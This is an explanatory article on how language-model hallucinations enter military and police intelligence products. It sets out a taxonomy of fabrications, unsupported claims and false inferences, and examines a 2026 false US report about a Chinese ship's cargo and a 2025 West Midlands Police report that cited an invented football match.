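# False intelligence written by language models in military reports and plans

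## How intelligence reports and plans are written, and what counts as a hallucination

Armed forces and intelligence services use language models, the kind of software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to summarise reports and draft assessments and plans. The models sometimes write false or unsupported statements, such as a reference to a source that does not exist, a unit placed in the wrong town, or a conclusion that goes beyond the evidence. Researchers call these statements hallucinations. They matter more in military documents than in most others because people act on these documents without ever seeing the material behind them. One documented case is a false US report in 2026 about a Chinese ship's cargo.

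Long before language models, military staffs built their procedures around analysts' misreadings and adversaries' lies. Whether those procedures also catch a hallucination depends a good deal on when the model's text enters the reporting and planning process.

### From an intercept to a plan

Collectors pick up raw material, such as an intercepted radio call, a satellite image, a web page or a conversation with a refugee, that is not yet intelligence. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Intelligence, Counter-intelligence and Security Support to Joint Operations* (2023), the country's main doctrine on the subject, describes intelligence as the product of a cycle. Commanders state what they need to know, specialists gather material, analysts turn it into something usable, and the staff sends the result to whoever needs it.

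A specialist handles the material first. A linguist translates the radio call, an imagery analyst judges that the shapes beside a railway are tanks, and an open-source analyst reads the web page and considers who runs the site. Each writes a single-source report, which rests on one kind of collection. The US Army's *Intelligence Analysis* (2020), a manual for junior and mid-grade analysts, describes this as the work of small dedicated cells, such as a division's signals intelligence cell. The cell grades both the source and the information, then passes the result to the all-source analysts, who come back to the cell with questions.

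All-source analysts compare reports of different kinds, such as an intercept and an image, to see where they agree or contradict each other. They then combine the information that holds up into one picture. They should be ready to justify their conclusions when the unit's intelligence officer, whom they support, presents the result to the commander.

The US Army illustrates this process with one hour of reporting. A division commander wants to know whether an enemy division will use its tank brigade to push south. Analysts receive six reports, set two aside as irrelevant and keep four, including a sighting of about 28 or 30 tanks in convoy, 40 kilometres north of a US brigade's forward positions. On its own, the sighting suggests possible reinforcements, likely to arrive within 24 to 48 hours. Alongside reports from several sources that a tank brigade is preparing to advance, it contributes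 to a much bolder judgement that the brigade will most likely advance within 12 hours if the enemy sees an opening. The analysts confirm the brigade's role only after asking for more collection. Each step from a count of vehicles to a statement about intentions is reasonable, but a planner who reads only the last sentence cannot tell how much somebody saw and how much somebody inferred.

Next, the intelligence staff writes the estimate, which sets out what the enemy could do and ranks the options by probability. The planning staff develops its own options in response and tests them in a war game, with the intelligence analysts supplying the enemy's likely reactions. The war game gives the rest of the staff a chance to object. The commander then chooses an option, and the order goes out with an intelligence annex.

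How much review a product gets depends on the time available. The UK Ministry of Defence wants the analyst, a colleague, a supervisor or an independent challenger to check that the product answers the question, that its reasoning is sound, and that a reader can tell facts from assumptions and judgements. None of these checks explicitly requires anyone to go back to the original intercept. Urgent material can skip most of this review. The US Army lets unevaluated "combat information" go straight to a tactical commander when it would otherwise arrive too late. It also accepts that a brigade commander may act on a single report from a human source, despite the significant risk.

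Tracing a claim back from the plan is harder than following it forward. Analysts record where their information came from as an audit trail, but that record is separate from the finished text. The UK Ministry of Defence counts it as an advantage that blending several feeds disguises the source, because the product may then carry a lower classification and reach more people. In circular reporting, several agencies pass on the same original report, and it comes back looking like several confirmations. An invented claim can gather support this way as easily as a real one.

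### The main staff products

An order of battle lists an adversary's units with their strength, equipment, commanders and locations. An intelligence summary is a regular report on the situation. A US brigade in a forward combat zone will probably publish one every 12 hours. The enemy situation assessment, usually part of that summary, interprets what enemy forces are doing and can do next. A target folder contains the staff's information on one possible target, such as a bridge or a headquarters, including its location, function and surroundings. A staff estimate is a staff section's running judgement of whether the current operation is going to plan and whether the next one is feasible. A course of action is one of the alternative plans a staff presents to a commander. Intelligence officers also use the phrase for the enemy's options, and normally present the most likely and the most dangerous.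 The intelligence annex is issued with the operation order. It describes the enemy and the terrain, and lists what subordinate units must find out.

Much of this work consists of condensing and rewriting other text, which explains the appeal of language models. In *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, Johansson and Riihonen (2025) asked Microsoft Copilot, then running on GPT-4 Turbo, now an old model, about military uses for language models. Its suggestions included summarizing operational reports and intelligence briefings, and it did well on a mission report they gave it. When they repeated the conversation on another day, the list of suggestions was different.

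### How a language model produces text

A language model is a program that continues text. Its developers train it on a very large amount of writing to predict which token (a word or piece of a word) is likely to come next. Given a prompt, the program computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The pick usually involves some randomness, so the same question can produce different answers. Factual accuracy is not the direct goal of this procedure, as Cossio (2025) points out in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*. The program produces true sentences when they are also the probable ones. Developers add further training to make correct answers more probable, but the program still generates text one token at a time.

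References to source reports are especially awkward for a military staff. A model can write "Signals report 207, 12 March" as easily as any other text. It may well invent a report number when it lacks the real one, partly because training tends to reward a guess over a blank.

A model's training also stops at some date, so it doesn't include yesterday's intercepts. To fill this gap, retrieval software searches a store of documents for passages relevant to the question and adds them to the prompt. The model then answers from those passages, often with a citation for each statement. Tying each statement to a text that supports it is called grounding. The passages make the answer far more likely to match the documents, but they don't guarantee it. The search may return the wrong passage or an old one. Cossio also describes cases in which the relevant source was in the prompt and the model still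 drew an unjustified inference from what it had learned in training.

An agent is a language model that carries out a task in several steps, choosing its own searches and tools. To write a paragraph on enemy artillery in one sector, an agent might search the report database, run a second search on a unit name from the first results, calculate distances with a mapping tool and then draft the text. It works in a loop in which the model's output names a tool, the tool's result is added to the prompt, and the model continues from there. This lets an agent follow up a lead or check a figure, which a single answer cannot do, but it also lets the agent build on its own mistakes. Cossio describes a "snowball effect" in long conversations, where new wrong inferences rest on earlier ones, and the same can happen in an agent's working notes. For example, if the first search returns a garbled unit name,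 the second search looks for the wrong unit.

### Fabrications, unsupported claims and false inferences

A hallucination is a statement that a model presents as fact although it is false or has no support. The word covers several faults. A fabrication is a source, unit, place, event or quotation that the model made up. An unsupported claim may be true, but the documents given to the model, or cited for the claim, do not support it. A false inference is a wrong conclusion drawn from real sources.

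*The Limits of Intuition*, a War on the Rocks article about US Army analysts, describes an analytic argument as a conclusion, the evidence, and the logic that links the two. A fabrication is false evidence, a false inference is faulty logic applied to sound evidence, and an unsupported claim is a conclusion with neither evidence nor logic to support it. The categories overlap slightly, since a statement that rests on an invented source is also unsupported. It makes sense to call such a statement a fabrication because that name is more specific.

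Researchers also separate faithfulness, which is whether a text matches its source, from factuality, which is whether it matches the world. Cossio gives the example of a model that receives the sentence "The Nile originates in Central Africa" and answers that the river originates in the mountain ranges of Central Africa. He counts the mountains as an error because the source does not mention them. Yet the river's most distant headwaters do rise in highlands, so the answer is unfaithful but arguably true. A model that accurately summarises a source that is wrong is faithful but not factual. The distinction is useful to a staff because an analyst can check a sentence against its source today, even when nobody can yet check whether it is true, as with a prediction that the tank brigade will attack tomorrow.

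Some theorists use "hallucination" much more broadly, for any output that differs from the one correct answer. Cossio recounts a proof that, under this definition, every computable language model must hallucinate on some inputs. For any given set of models, the proof constructs a set of correct answers on which they all fail. The result is about error in general, so it does not distinguish an invented witness from an outdated address. It also assumes a known correct answer, which an intelligence staff seldom has.

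Outdated data is a different problem. The US Army gives the example of an analyst using reports no more than 45 days old on an armoured division in its barracks. Those reports may quickly become irrelevant once the situation changes. A model that repeats an old report correctly, including its date, has not hallucinated. If it drops the date and writes "is" where the source supports only "was", it has made an unsupported claim. Published categories do not separate these problems as strictly. Cossio classes 12 per cent of identified hallucinations as errors of time, but his example is the statement that Haruki Murakami won the Nobel Prize in 2016. Murakami had not won it in that year or any earlier one, so the error did not come from outdated information.

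People also garble details. In the US Army example above, "28 or 30" tanks become "28 to 30" a few pages later. Two rocket launchers are first described as traveling west to east and later as "maneuvering north", which may just be loose wording for "in the north". These slips are harmless and nobody would call them hallucinations, but the same changes in a model's summary might well be called that. The difference is where the error came from, which a reader often cannot tell from the text.

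In a deception, the report accurately repeats a real source, but someone outside has supplied a false claim that they want the staff to believe. The UK Ministry of Defence warns that a reliable source can be wrong through honest error or because the enemy has taken control of it. Deception planners know that analysts look for corroboration, so they now feed several sources at once. A model that faithfully summarises a planted document passes on a deception, but any false details it adds are hallucinations. It is more useful to keep the word "hallucination" for faults that arise in the model's writing, although "a false statement presented as fact" would literally include stale and planted claims too. The remedies differ, since using a more recent document, for example, does not correct a report that cites a witness the model invented.

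### Five claims in one paragraph

Suppose a brigade's intelligence section has a model draft the enemy paragraph of its summary for 12 March. The model receives three documents: imagery report 112 and signals report 207, both of 12 March, and signals report 171 of 3 March. The unit, the places and the reports are imaginary. The draft reads:

> Eleven tanks are in the rail yard at Dorva (imagery report 112, 12 March). A prisoner from the 9th Rifle Brigade's artillery says it has two days' supply of ammunition (interrogation report 31, 11 March). Colonel Rell has commanded the brigade since January (signals report 207, 12 March). The brigade has ordered fuel for a move on 14 March, so it will attack eastwards that day (signals report 207, 12 March). Its headquarters is in the agricultural college at Kessen (signals report 171, 3 March).

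Signals report 207 is the transcript of a call in which the brigade's supply officer orders fuel for 14 March and gives no destination. The brigade is in fact going west to refit. It moved its headquarters out of Kessen on 9 March, but the report of that move is not one of the three documents. Colonel Rell did take command in January.

| Claim | Does the cited source bear it out? | Is it true on 12 March? | Verdict |
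|---|---|---|---|
| Eleven tanks at Dorva | Yes | Yes | Sound |
| Prisoner on ammunition | No such report or prisoner | Unknown | Fabrication |
| Colonel Rell in command | No | Yes | Unsupported claim |
| Attack on 14 March | The fuel order yes, the attack no | No | False inference |
| Headquarters at Kessen | Yes, as of 3 March | No | Out of date |

The sentence about the tanks is faithful to the image because it claims only what the image shows. If the model had written "eleven tanks of the 9th Rifle Brigade", it would have added a unit name that the image doesn't show. If the tanks turned out to be inflatable decoys, the original sentence would still be faithful to the image, and the error would be due to the enemy's deception.

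A reader who searches for interrogation report 31 will not find it. In a classified system, this does not prove that the report was invented, because it might be stored where the reader has no access. Even if the figure of two days happened to be correct, the sentence would still be a fabrication, because it cites a source that does not exist.

The claim about Colonel Rell takes more work to check. Report 207 exists and concerns the right brigade, so the claim will pass a check that the citation is real. Someone has to read the transcript to notice that it doesn't name a commander. An officer who already knows of Rell will probably accept the sentence because it is true. But the model could have written the same words if Rell had left in February, and nothing in the three documents would have revealed the error.

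The claim about the attack partly holds up even under a careful reading of the source, because the call, the fuel and the date are all there. The error is in inferring an attack from them. To see that, a reviewer has to ask what else a brigade might want fuel for, which takes judgement and more time than looking up a number. The claim about the headquarters at Kessen matches its source completely, so a reviewer will catch the error only through a later report or some unease about a nine-day-old date.

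Then the paragraph goes to the people writing the estimate. They need the enemy's most likely course of action, and the sentence about 14 March gives them one. An attack on that date is hard to reconcile with artillery that is down to two days' ammunition, so a careful analyst may question it. But an analyst in a hurry writes "attack expected 14 March" and leaves out the number of the signals report, which then appears only in the summary.

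## The false US report about a Chinese ship's cargo, 2026

In the spring of 2026, while the United States was at war with Iran, an intelligence report circulating in the US military falsely claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. An analyst had written the report with the help of a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. US forces were preparing to board the ship when officials discovered the error. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

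The sources are anonymous and the documents are secret, so the credibility of each part of the story depends a good deal on how many people vouched for it.

### From the manifest to the boarding party

The analyst, who worked for the Hawaii-based Special Operations Command Pacific, asked a chatbot to analyse the ship's manifest, or cargo list. According to Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026), which quotes CNN's text, the chatbot "fused together" open-source intelligence and secret signals intelligence from government holdings. Its answer was that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, and circulated it.

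The military started planning to intercept the ship. Armed personnel prepared to board and aircraft took off. Just before the operation, officials examined the report more closely and learned that the analyst had used AI. They found that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and the boarding didn't happen.

CNN's paragraphs on the operation, included in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), give the following sources for these events.

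| Part of the account | CNN's sources |
|---|---|
| The military planned to intercept the ship | Four |
| Armed personnel were preparing to board | Two |
| Military aircraft were in the air | Two, one of whom also described the boarding party |
| The report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war" | One |

The reports of the boarding party and the aircraft rest on three people in total. Raw Story cites four sources for the analyst's question to the chatbot. Unfortunately, neither Raw Story nor ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) gives the number of sources for the second use of AI, which may have caused much of the harm.

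Four people's agreement that there was a plan to intercept a ship is decent evidence of one, but it would be stronger if readers knew that the four had learned of the plan separately. The phrase "almost started a war", which most headlines repeated, is one person's judgement about something that did not happen. US forces had already seized cargo going from China to Iran in November 2025, when special operations forces boarded a ship in the Indian Ocean and took goods meant for companies that supply Iran's missile program (Faucon and Seligman, *U.S. Forces Raid Ship, Seize Cargo Headed to Iran from China*, 2025). In April 2026 the US seized an Iranian-flagged ship in the Gulf of Oman. President Trump said it held "a gift from China", which Beijing denied (AFP, *China denies US-detained ship in Middle East contained 'gift' for Iran*, 2026). Neither seizure led to fighting with China. Boarding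 a Chinese vessel on a false charge would have been more dangerous than seizing an Iranian one, so it is fair to say that the report risked a war, though "almost started" one is probably too strong.

Those seizures may also help explain why people believed the report, though nothing published connects the two. Officers who had recently seen weapons-related cargo going from China to Iran had less reason to be surprised by another such shipment, and people tend to check a claim less when it fits what they already think.

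Raw Story reported that Special Operations Command Pacific and the Pentagon declined to comment to CNN, while ynet reported that they did not respond. Neither account contains a confirmation or a denial.

### What is still unknown

CNN could not learn what the cargo was, according to *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*in The Jerusalem Post. The ship could, for example, have been carrying industrial equipment that has some use in a weapons program but is much more often used in factories, in which case the chatbot's answer would be a bad overstatement. If the cargo was furniture, the answer would be hard to explain at all.

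It is also unclear which chatbot the analyst used. ynet does not say whether it was a commercial product or a government system, but cites a former senior official who said that the government's internal tools are not necessarily very different from commercial ones. Officials also told CNN, according to The Jerusalem Post, that different parts of the government use different tools under different orders and safety standards. A letter from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026), names companies whose technology the Pentagon had agreed to put on its classified networks, including SpaceX, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. The Pentagon announced those agreements on 1 May, but the incident happened at an unspecified point in the spring, so the analyst may well have used an older tool.

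The choice of tool matters because it affects whether software or a person selected the secret intercepts used as evidence. A chatbot on a classified network could have searched the databases and added the results to its own prompt, and it might have fetched an intercept about another ship with a similar name. Alternatively, the analyst may have chosen the intercepts and pasted them in, which would have been a serious security breach if the chatbot was a public one. CNN's reference to "government holdings" is weak evidence that the chatbot had its own access to the databases.

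The analyst's prompts are also unknown. A model asked "Could any of this cargo serve a nuclear weapons program?" is more likely to suggest a weapons use than one asked "What is this ship carrying?", because many industrial goods could serve such a program. The intercepts may have concerned the ship, its owner, the buyer of the goods, or something else.

Some of the chat may survive in a log. *Trump's AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that the US National Archives wants agencies to keep AI usage and results as records when staff rely on them for decisions or official business, but lets each agency judge when that applies. An intelligence report that set off a military operation should qualify on any reading, but there is no guarantee that the chat was kept.

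### Fabrication or false inference

CNN's wording makes a false inference the better guess. It reported that the chatbot "inaccurately identified the material the ship was carrying", which sounds like a wrong reading of a real manifest. A smuggler would not list "nuclear weapons components" on a manifest, so a reader with only the manifest would have to infer that they were aboard. The other evidence was open-source material and signals intelligence, so much depends on what the intercepts said.

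Take a hypothetical manifest that lists "vacuum pumps, 40 crates". Suppose that in a real intercept an Iranian buyer asks when the pumps will arrive, and that a trade website links the buyer to a physics laboratory. If a model concludes from this that the pumps are for a bomb, it has drawn a false inference, as a person might. If the intercept is about a different shipment but the model cites it for this one, the claim about the cargo is unsupported. If there is no such intercept, or no line about pumps in the manifest, the model has fabricated its evidence. A single report could easily contain all of these faults.

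To settle the matter, an investigator would need the manifest, the intercepts, any web pages, the chat log, and the finished report. Comparing the log with the sources would show what the chatbot added, and comparing the report with the log would show what the reformatting added. Without these records, the phrase "entirely false", from CNN's one source, does not help much. It might suggest something worse than a conclusion that overstated the evidence, but people also describe such conclusions as entirely false.

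It is unclear what the officials established. They may have learned what the ship was carrying, or they may only have found that nothing in the sources pointed to nuclear parts. The latter would be enough reason to stop a boarding, but it would not show that the claim was false.

The label makes a practical difference, because looking up an intercept's number could expose an invented intercept but not a misread one.

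### What the second use of AI did

The chatbot's first answer appeared on a screen, probably just below the analyst's question. Anyone who saw it there would have known that a machine had written it, and could have asked a follow-up question. The answer may have included hedges such as "possibly" or "consistent with", but how heavily it was hedged is unknown.

The second use of AI turned this answer into a standard intelligence report, which ynet describes as the kind of document that military decision-makers are used to treating as reliable. They have good reason to, because normally someone has handled the raw material before such a report goes out, has considered how far to trust it, and can answer questions about it. A language model can reproduce the layout that signals this work even when no one has done it.

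In the imaginary case of the pumps, the chat might have read, "The pumps could have nuclear applications, and the buyer may have ties to a laboratory." In a report, this could easily become "The vessel is transporting components for a nuclear weapons program", with a similar subject line. The "could" and "may" are lost partly because reports tend to be written in short declarative sentences and partly because a subject line has little room for them. The report also omits the chatbot's role. A report form has places for a date, a subject and sources, but one designed before chatbots is unlikely to have a place to record that a program, not a person, connected the sources.

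The finished report no longer shows the claim's provenance, the record of where it came from and what people and programs did to it. A reader might see open sources and signals intelligence behind the claim and think that each had confirmed it separately, although only the chatbot had combined them.

A reviewer who compared the report with the chat might have found nothing wrong, because the error was already in the chat and reformatting can reproduce the chat's content accurately. Reformatting added no evidence for the false claim, but it made the claim look like an analyst's work.

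AI is not solely to blame. If the analyst had typed the chatbot's conclusion into the template by hand, the signs that it was uncertain and machine-written could still have been lost. But typing would have taken longer, and an analyst who has to fill in the source line may check the source. Automating that step removed a point at which the analyst might have reconsidered.

People also lose track of who said what when they rewrite, as the press coverage of this story shows. CNN had two sources for the boarding party and two for the aircraft, with one person in common. A day later, ynet attributed both details to all four sources. The Jerusalem Post credited the aircraft to "the two other sources". It also reported that a special operations analyst discovered that AI had produced the report, whereas CNN reported that officials discovered what the analyst had done. It placed the incident at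 a time when Trump was awaiting a September visit from Xi Jinping, although it happened in the spring. Readers can correct these errors by opening CNN's article, but the officers who received the report about the ship probably had no similar link to the chat.

### The checks before the boarding

The easiest check was for the analyst to find the line in the manifest that the chatbot had misidentified as nuclear components and look up what the item was. The manifest of a large container ship can run to thousands of lines, which is perhaps why the analyst wanted a chatbot, but checking one line is quick. The analyst could also have opened each intercept to see whether it was about this ship.

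The signals analysts who had handled the intercepts might have pointed out, for example, that a call concerned another vessel or that the translation of one word was doubtful. The US Army describes all-source analysts as taking their questions back to the small cell that processed the raw signals. An analyst who gets intercepts directly from a chatbot can easily skip this step.

A specialist in nuclear equipment would also have been useful. Deciding whether a piece of machinery belongs in a weapons program takes expertise that a special operations headquarters in Hawaii may not have had. It is not publicly known whether anyone consulted a specialist, or whether a supervisor reviewed the report before it circulated. A supervisor who read only the finished text would have seen a normal report on an alarming subject. If the report had stated that a chatbot identified the cargo, as US rules on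 citing AI are meant to ensure, a supervisor would have known which claim to check.

After that, it was up to the people who received the report to check it. A shipment of nuclear components ought to leave other traces, such as a purchase, a delivery to the port or a worried phone call. If no other agency had seen any of them, that was a reason for caution. In the US Army's example of the tank brigade, the analysts asked for more collection before they confirmed the brigade's role. Here a single report seems to have been enough to start the planning. Waiting for certainty could have meant losing the ship, so it made sense to prepare the operation and check the intelligence at the same time. The mistake was leaving the serious checking until aircraft were already in the air.

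Officials "dug deeper" just before the operation and found both the use of AI and the error. It is not clear what made them look. If someone always rereads the underlying intelligence before US forces board a foreign ship, then a safeguard worked, though only at the last possible moment. But the US was lucky if they looked only because one officer happened to feel uneasy.

The error was probably caught partly because the target was a Chinese ship, and the prospect of boarding one is frightening enough to make people read a report twice. A false paragraph about an Iranian warehouse would get less attention before a strike, and perhaps none afterwards, since there might be nobody left who both knew about the error and had a reason to call CNN. Published near-misses are therefore a poor guide to how often false reports of this kind circulate.

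### The senators' letter

Three senior Democratic senators called for an investigation soon after CNN's story of 18 September. They were Mark Warner, vice chairman of the intelligence committee; Jack Reed, the ranking Democrat on the armed services committee; and Chris Coons, the ranking Democrat on the subcommittee that funds defence. They wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. As quoted in IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026), they referred to "an aborted military interdiction operation driven by potential AI-hallucination". Kalaycı (2026) reported their call on 19 September in *Demokrat Senatörlerden Yapay Zeka Hatalarına Soruşturma Çağrısı*, and Targeted News Service carried a news release about it from one of the senators on 21 September.

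The word "potential" is accurate because the "public report" of the incident that the senators cited does not establish what kind of error the chatbot made. Warner's position gives him access to a great deal of secret material, but the letter relies on the press. He may have known no more than CNN's readers, or he may have been unable to say more in public.

The letter also cites the strike at Minab, Iran, which is a case of outdated data. According to Air Force Times, sources told CNN that the coordinates came from old intelligence that did not show a school at the site. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites sources who blamed people.

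The senators mentioned public reports that AI targeting platforms "have repeatedly generated spurious outputs" because of old data or hallucination. If those reports are right, the false report about the ship was not an isolated case. But the passages that IANS quotes name only two incidents, and the senators suspected hallucination in only one of them. They asked the inspectors general, the government's internal watchdogs, to find out whether there had been other significant failures that nobody had disclosed. Neither the letter nor CNN's account gives enough information to estimate how often such failures happen.

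The senators' proposed standard is harder to defend. They wrote that tradecraft should ensure that "no disseminated intelligence product contains AI-generated errors", but no intelligence service has ever prevented all human errors. The rest of their sentence is more practical because it singles out intelligence that could lead to an attack on a nuclear-armed adversary. Requiring someone to open the original sources before anyone acts on such a report would be achievable, and would probably have stopped this one. The senators put more of the blame on policy, and criticised the Pentagon for treating governance as an obstacle to the rapid adoption of AI.

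An inquiry that could cover the ship was already under way when CNN published its story. Three months earlier, in June, Brest (2026) reported in *Pentagon inspector general leading oversight of Iran war* that the inspectors general of the Pentagon, the State Department and the foreign aid agency USAID would review the war as a whole. It is unclear whether they would examine an operation that never took place.

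At the end of October, two senior House Democrats, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, brought up the ship again in a letter to President Trump. The letter was mainly about the president's own use of chatbots, with the ship as a supporting example. According to Wilkinson, they wrote that the near-miss "could have easily precipitated a war with China", and asked for a closed-door briefing by 11 November. Among other things, they wanted to know the rules for keeping users' prompts and the chatbots' responses, records that in the ship's case would show what the analyst asked.

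## The invented football match in a British police intelligence report, 2025

In October 2025 West Midlands Police, the force for Birmingham and the area around it, gave local safety officials an intelligence report that mentioned a football match between Maccabi Tel Aviv and West Ham United. The match never took place. The force's intelligence manager had got the claim about the match from Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot that can search the web.

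This police case is useful here because inspectors and MPs have published the false sentences, the dates on which officers passed them on, and the explanations officers gave afterwards. No military case has a comparable public record, and the account of the Chinese ship relies on anonymous sources.

The officials had to decide whether Maccabi's fans could attend a match at Aston Villa's ground in Birmingham on 6 November. They sat on a safety advisory group, a city council panel that includes the police. Within the police, a "gold" commander set the strategy, a "silver" commander wrote the plan, and "bronze" commanders each ran one part of it, such as intelligence.

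### From the search to the ban

Guildford (2026), then the force's chief constable, gave the dates of the Copilot search in a letter to Parliament's Home Affairs Committee. On 5 September 2025 the intelligence manager used Copilot to find out when Maccabi had last played in the UK, and emailed the results to the silver commander the same day. The silver commander noted the invented match in his plan. On 17 September the intelligence manager told the first meeting chaired at gold level about it.

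At that point the police still expected to let the fans in. They changed their minds in early October, according to *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026), a letter from the chief inspector of constabulary. On 1 October one of the force's officers spoke by video to Dutch commanders about the disorder around Maccabi's match against Ajax in Amsterdam in November 2024. The force also read several official Dutch reports on the disorder.

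The silver commander briefed the advisory group orally on 7 October. According to the Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), the gold commander then asked the group to review whether away fans should attend, and the chair wrote back asking for a "slightly more clear rationale". The gold commander replied on 10 October with a letter about Amsterdam. On 16 October, after a second oral briefing, the group decided that Maccabi should get no tickets. The prime minister called the decision wrong, and amid wider criticism the chair asked the police to put their intelligence in writing. They presented the written report, which included the West Ham match, on 24 October.

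So the group first decided to ban the fans eight days before it saw the report. Cooke reviewed recordings of both oral briefings and found no serious inaccuracy except one officer's figure for burnt flags. The invented match therefore did not get the fans banned, although some headlines came close to saying it did. The match would have been weak evidence anyway, because the sentence about it in the report gives only an opponent, a competition and a date.

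The errors may still have had some influence. The chair received the letter of 10 October, which contained several of them, before the group decided. Cooke also pointed out that the commanders had the false claims in mind when they made their recommendation. The chair later promised "a wholly fresh consideration of the issue" based on the written report, and the ban stood. That may be why the Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), the police watchdog, wrote that the briefing of 24 October "underpinned" the ban, although taken literally this conflicts with Cooke's dates.

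### Two denials and an admission

On 1 December, MPs questioned Guildford about the match. He replied that it was the result of "some social media scraping" and that the force stood by the document's "key tenets", according to the JC, a British Jewish newspaper. He denied that the match came from an AI search. On 6 January 2026 he told the MPs, "We do not use AI." He said an officer had found nothing in the football intelligence systems and had "basically Googled" earlier matches, according to Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error*.

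Guildford had told Cooke's inspectors the same thing about AI. Another person from the force told them that the match came from Copilot and called it "an AI hallucination". Guildford wrote to the committee on 12 January to correct his evidence and apologise. He said he had learned of Copilot's role only on Friday 9 January.

The Google explanation was partly true. According to Guildford, the chief constable, the force's dedicated football officer had also searched Google, and he had been told about that search instead of the one that used Copilot. The Home Affairs Committee accepted that he had not misled it on purpose. But others in the force knew about the use of Copilot by 6 January, and the committee criticised his "remarkable lack of professional curiosity" in failing to find out after MPs had already asked him. It had also seen evidence that the use of Copilot was unauthorised, which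 may help explain why whoever used it did not say so.

It is still unclear how Copilot arrived at the match. It may have misread a web page about fixtures, or it may have produced the match without a source. Neither Cooke nor Guildford quoted the prompt or the answer. Either way, the match counts as a fabrication because it never took place. If a website had listed the match by mistake and Copilot had repeated it accurately, the error would be the website's, but nobody involved has pointed to such a page.

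### The match beside the other errors

Cooke listed eight inaccuracies in the written report, and made clear that there were others.

| What the police wrote | What Cooke found | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Maccabi played West Ham on 9 November 2023 | There was no such match | Copilot |
| The Dutch deployed 5,000 officers | The Dutch gave the figure as 1,200 | Probably human |
| Over 200 travelling fans had links to the Israeli army | The police ran several sources together and stated the result as fact | Unclear |
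| 500 to 600 fans apparently targeted Muslim communities on purpose | Fans targeted individuals, and there was no significant disorder outside the city centre | Unclear |
| These fans tore down Palestinian flags | Official reports record three incidents with flags | Unclear |
| They seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | There was one report of an assault on one driver | Unclear |
| They threw members of the public into the river | One Maccabi fan went into a canal, apparently at the hands of a pro-Palestinian group | Unclear |
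| Several Dutch officers suffered injuries | One officer lost some hearing | Unclear |

The figure of 5,000 officers probably came from people rather than a chatbot. The Dutch commanders told Cooke's inspectors that they had mentioned 5,000 during the video call, as the number of officers they understood had policed a match of the Israeli national team in Paris. The force's own records of the call give about 2,000 for Amsterdam, and the gold commander used 2,000 in his letter of 10 October, but two weeks later the number was 5,000. Somebody seems to have attached the Paris figure to Amsterdam. Guildford called it a "professional assumption". His first explanation of the West Ham match was wrong, so this one calls for some caution too, but it fits what the Dutch commanders remember.

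The evidence is weaker for the remaining six claims. The Home Affairs Committee reported that, according to confidential evidence, "some of the key claims" about Amsterdam originated from a query to Copilot, but it did not identify them. It added that some of the information in the letter of 10 October came from an AI search. Its footnote refers to the part of the December hearing in which MPs asked about the 500 to 600 fans, the 200 with army links and the people in the river. At least one of those three claims may well have come from Copilot, though this is a guess based on the footnote. It is clear only that AI produced at least one of the eight errors, and probably more.

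The river claim shows how hard it is to separate Copilot's errors from human ones. In the letter of 10 October, as the committee quotes it, "people were thrown into the river", with no indication of who threw them. In the report of 24 October, Maccabi fans threw innocent members of the public into the river. The Dutch reports describe one victim, a Maccabi fan. Copilot may have hallucinated the vague version, and an officer may then have wrongly inferred who the culprits were. Or an officer may have misheard the Dutch, and Copilot had nothing to do with it.

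Three of the eight errors turned one person in the Dutch evidence into several people in the police report. Either a model or an officer could have made these mistakes.

### How the errors survived

The claim about the West Ham match passed from an email to a plan, a briefing and then a report over almost seven weeks. Fixture lists are public, and anyone who handled the claim could have checked it in a minute or two. Nobody did, probably because it was dull and came from the intelligence manager, whose job was to know such things.

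Cooke found that some material in the written report had bypassed the force's intelligence structure, and that the bronze commander for intelligence had no part in preparing it. As a result, the force relied on material it had not properly validated. This was a serious failure, but it probably does not explain the invented match. The match originally came from the intelligence manager, so sending the draft back to the intelligence staff would have helped only if a second person had checked the fixture. The bypass probably mattered more for the claims about Amsterdam, because somebody needed to compare those with the Dutch reports line by line.

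Cooke noted that the force's officers had assessed official Dutch accounts that confirm the person in the canal was a Maccabi fan. The force therefore already had the correct version when the silver commander sent out the wrong one, with approval from the most senior level of the force.

Nobody recorded the video call of 1 October. The officer who took part made handwritten notes and briefed the silver commander that day and the gold commander the next morning. According to Guildford, the officer typed the notes into an email on 9 October and did not keep the originals. When the Dutch police later disputed the British account, Cooke could not establish what they had said or how the officer had understood it. Guildford suggested to MPs that politicians had pressed the Dutch to change their story, and the original notes might have shown whether it had changed.

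The report also mixed information from the call with material from other sources. In late November the Dutch police told The Sunday Times that they did not recognise parts of the report. Cooke thought this unsurprising, since only some of the content had come from them. Readers in the advisory group could not easily have known which parts came from the Dutch police.

Senior officers then repeated the claims. Guildford defended the account of Amsterdam to MPs on 1 December, after the Dutch had contradicted it in the press. One officer told Cooke that the force had based its main media messages on the silver commander's report, so people who heard the same claim in an interview might have mistaken it for confirmation.

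The Home Affairs Committee also blamed the advisory group for accepting the recommendation on so little evidence that it had to ask for more afterwards. Members could have read about the events in Amsterdam, which were on the public record. The group asked the police twice for a fuller justification, and each time it received more claims, several of them false. It would have done better to ask for the sources. But the group existed to advise on matters such as crowd safety, and the committee concluded that such groups are not equipped to challenge police intelligence.

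### The finding of confirmation bias

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek and accept evidence that fits what a person already believes. Cooke concluded that it had affected both the content of the police assessments and how forcefully officers presented them.

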